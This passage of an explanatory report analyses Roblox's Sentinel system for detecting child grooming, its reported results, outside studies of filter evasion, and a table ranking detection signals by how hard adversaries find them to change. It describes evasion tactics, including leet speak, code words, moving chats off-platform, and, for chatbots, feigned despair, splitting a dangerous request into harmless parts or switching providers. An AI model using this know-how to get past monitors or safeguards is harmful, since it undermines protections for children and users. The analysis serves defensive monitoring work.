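Skewness can also mislead. A harmless user who sends 99 messages with a score of 0.1 and one with a score of 0.9 has a skewness of 9.8 too, so Roblox needs another rule to protect people who make one odd remark. And a groomer whose messages were all slightly suspicious would have almost no skewness. Roblox says Sentinel also flags users whose messages closely match the harmful examples overall, which might catch this groomer if the match were close enough.

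#### What Roblox reported and what others could check

In the first half of 2025, Sentinel helped Roblox send about 1,200 reports of possible child exploitation to America's National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC). Roblox attributed 35% of the cases it detected to Sentinel, and said that it found many of them before anyone could complain. It didn't publish how many users Sentinel flagged, how many of those the analysts cleared or how many groomers Sentinel missed. The 35% covers only the cases Roblox detected, so if Roblox detected one case in ten, for example, Sentinel would have found 3.5% of all cases.

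A Roblox representative told S&P Global that by April 2026, 75% of the company's reports to NCMEC began with an algorithm rather than a user's complaint. This figure covers all of Roblox's algorithms, so it can't be compared directly with the 35%. The share might have risen because the algorithms improved, because the company used them more widely, or because users complained less.

The number of reports is also a poor measure of how useful they are. In a letter to US Senator Chuck Grassley, Roblox (2026) described changes it had made after NCMEC asked for clearer and faster identification of cases involving sadistic exploitation. Since January 2026, Roblox staff have been able to tag such cases when the company's systems detect them.

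In *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox*, Kaushik, Brown and colleagues (2026) studied about two million chat messages from four popular games. Roblox gives outsiders no direct access to its chat data, so the team recorded the chat window on video and transcribed it with software, according to Help Net Security's *Roblox chat moderation gets bypassed by leet speak and code words*. The recordings covered 105,214 users over 336 hours. Roblox's filter had let through grooming attempts, sexual messages to children, threats of violence and references to self-harm.

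The study tested the filter that blocks messages, not Sentinel, which could have flagged some of the same users without anyone in the game noticing. So it shows that harmful messages got past one layer of Roblox's defences, but not how many of the senders went undetected by all of them. It also covered public servers, while groomers usually prefer to talk to a child alone.

In February 2026, Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, said it would test whether Roblox had kept nine promises (*Roblox on notice over ongoing concerns about online child grooming*). They include making the accounts of users under 16 private by default and letting parents control whether adults can contact these users. Roblox needs to know which users are adults to carry out these measures, but it doesn't need to infer their intent.

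#### How offenders adapt

The simplest way to evade a filter is to change the spelling. Roblox users got past the platform's filter by replacing letters with numbers and using code words. A system that compares meanings should catch these messages better than a list of banned words, but it must first learn what a new code word means. Sentinel's harmful examples come from conversations that moderators have already identified, so a groomer who talks differently from known groomers may take longer to find.

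Offenders can also leave a platform that monitors them. Families who have sued Roblox and the messaging service Discord allege that adults met children in Roblox's games and then persuaded them to continue on Discord, where Roblox can't read the conversation. Roblox tries to prevent this by blocking phone numbers and usernames in chat, and it belongs to Lantern, a project through which companies share warnings about accounts that endanger children. The move is risky for groomers because they have to suggest it while Roblox can still read their messages. But someone who wants dangerous information from a chatbot can switch to another company's chatbot without persuading anyone to come along.

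### Signals ranked by what they cost to change

The studies of filings, spam, fake accounts and grooming don't use a common scale to measure how hard each signal is to change, so the order below, from easiest to hardest, is a judgment.

| Signal | What an adversary has to do to change it |
|---|---|
| Particular words and spellings | Use a synonym or a code word, which takes seconds |
| Tone and stated purpose | Have a language model rewrite the text; this is risky only if a false statement has consequences, as it can for a listed company |
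| The balance of harmless and harmful activity | Spend time on small talk or add links to popular products, though some detectors ignore this or even treat it as suspicious |
| A long, clean record | Wait for months, or buy or steal somebody else's account |
| Several accounts serving the same customers | Run many more accounts or sell less to each customer |
| A request to move somewhere private | Stay where the monitor can read everything that follows |
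| The act the scheme depends on | Give up the scheme: a fake follower has to follow the customer, and a groomer who wants a meeting has to propose one |

Expressions of despair or goodwill to a chatbot belong in the second row, and a request for the dangerous detail itself belongs in the last row, unless the attacker can split the request into harmless parts or get the detail elsewhere. The fifth row would move up the table if the attacker were a government that can afford thousands of accounts.

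The signals that are hardest to fake often arrive late. Vogt and colleagues give an example of a chat in which the warning comes only once the adult is discussing a meeting, when the child may already be in danger. A monitor that waits for these signals will wrongly flag fewer harmless people, but it has to act within minutes when one appears. Signals that are easier to fake can still help decide which conversations to watch that closely.
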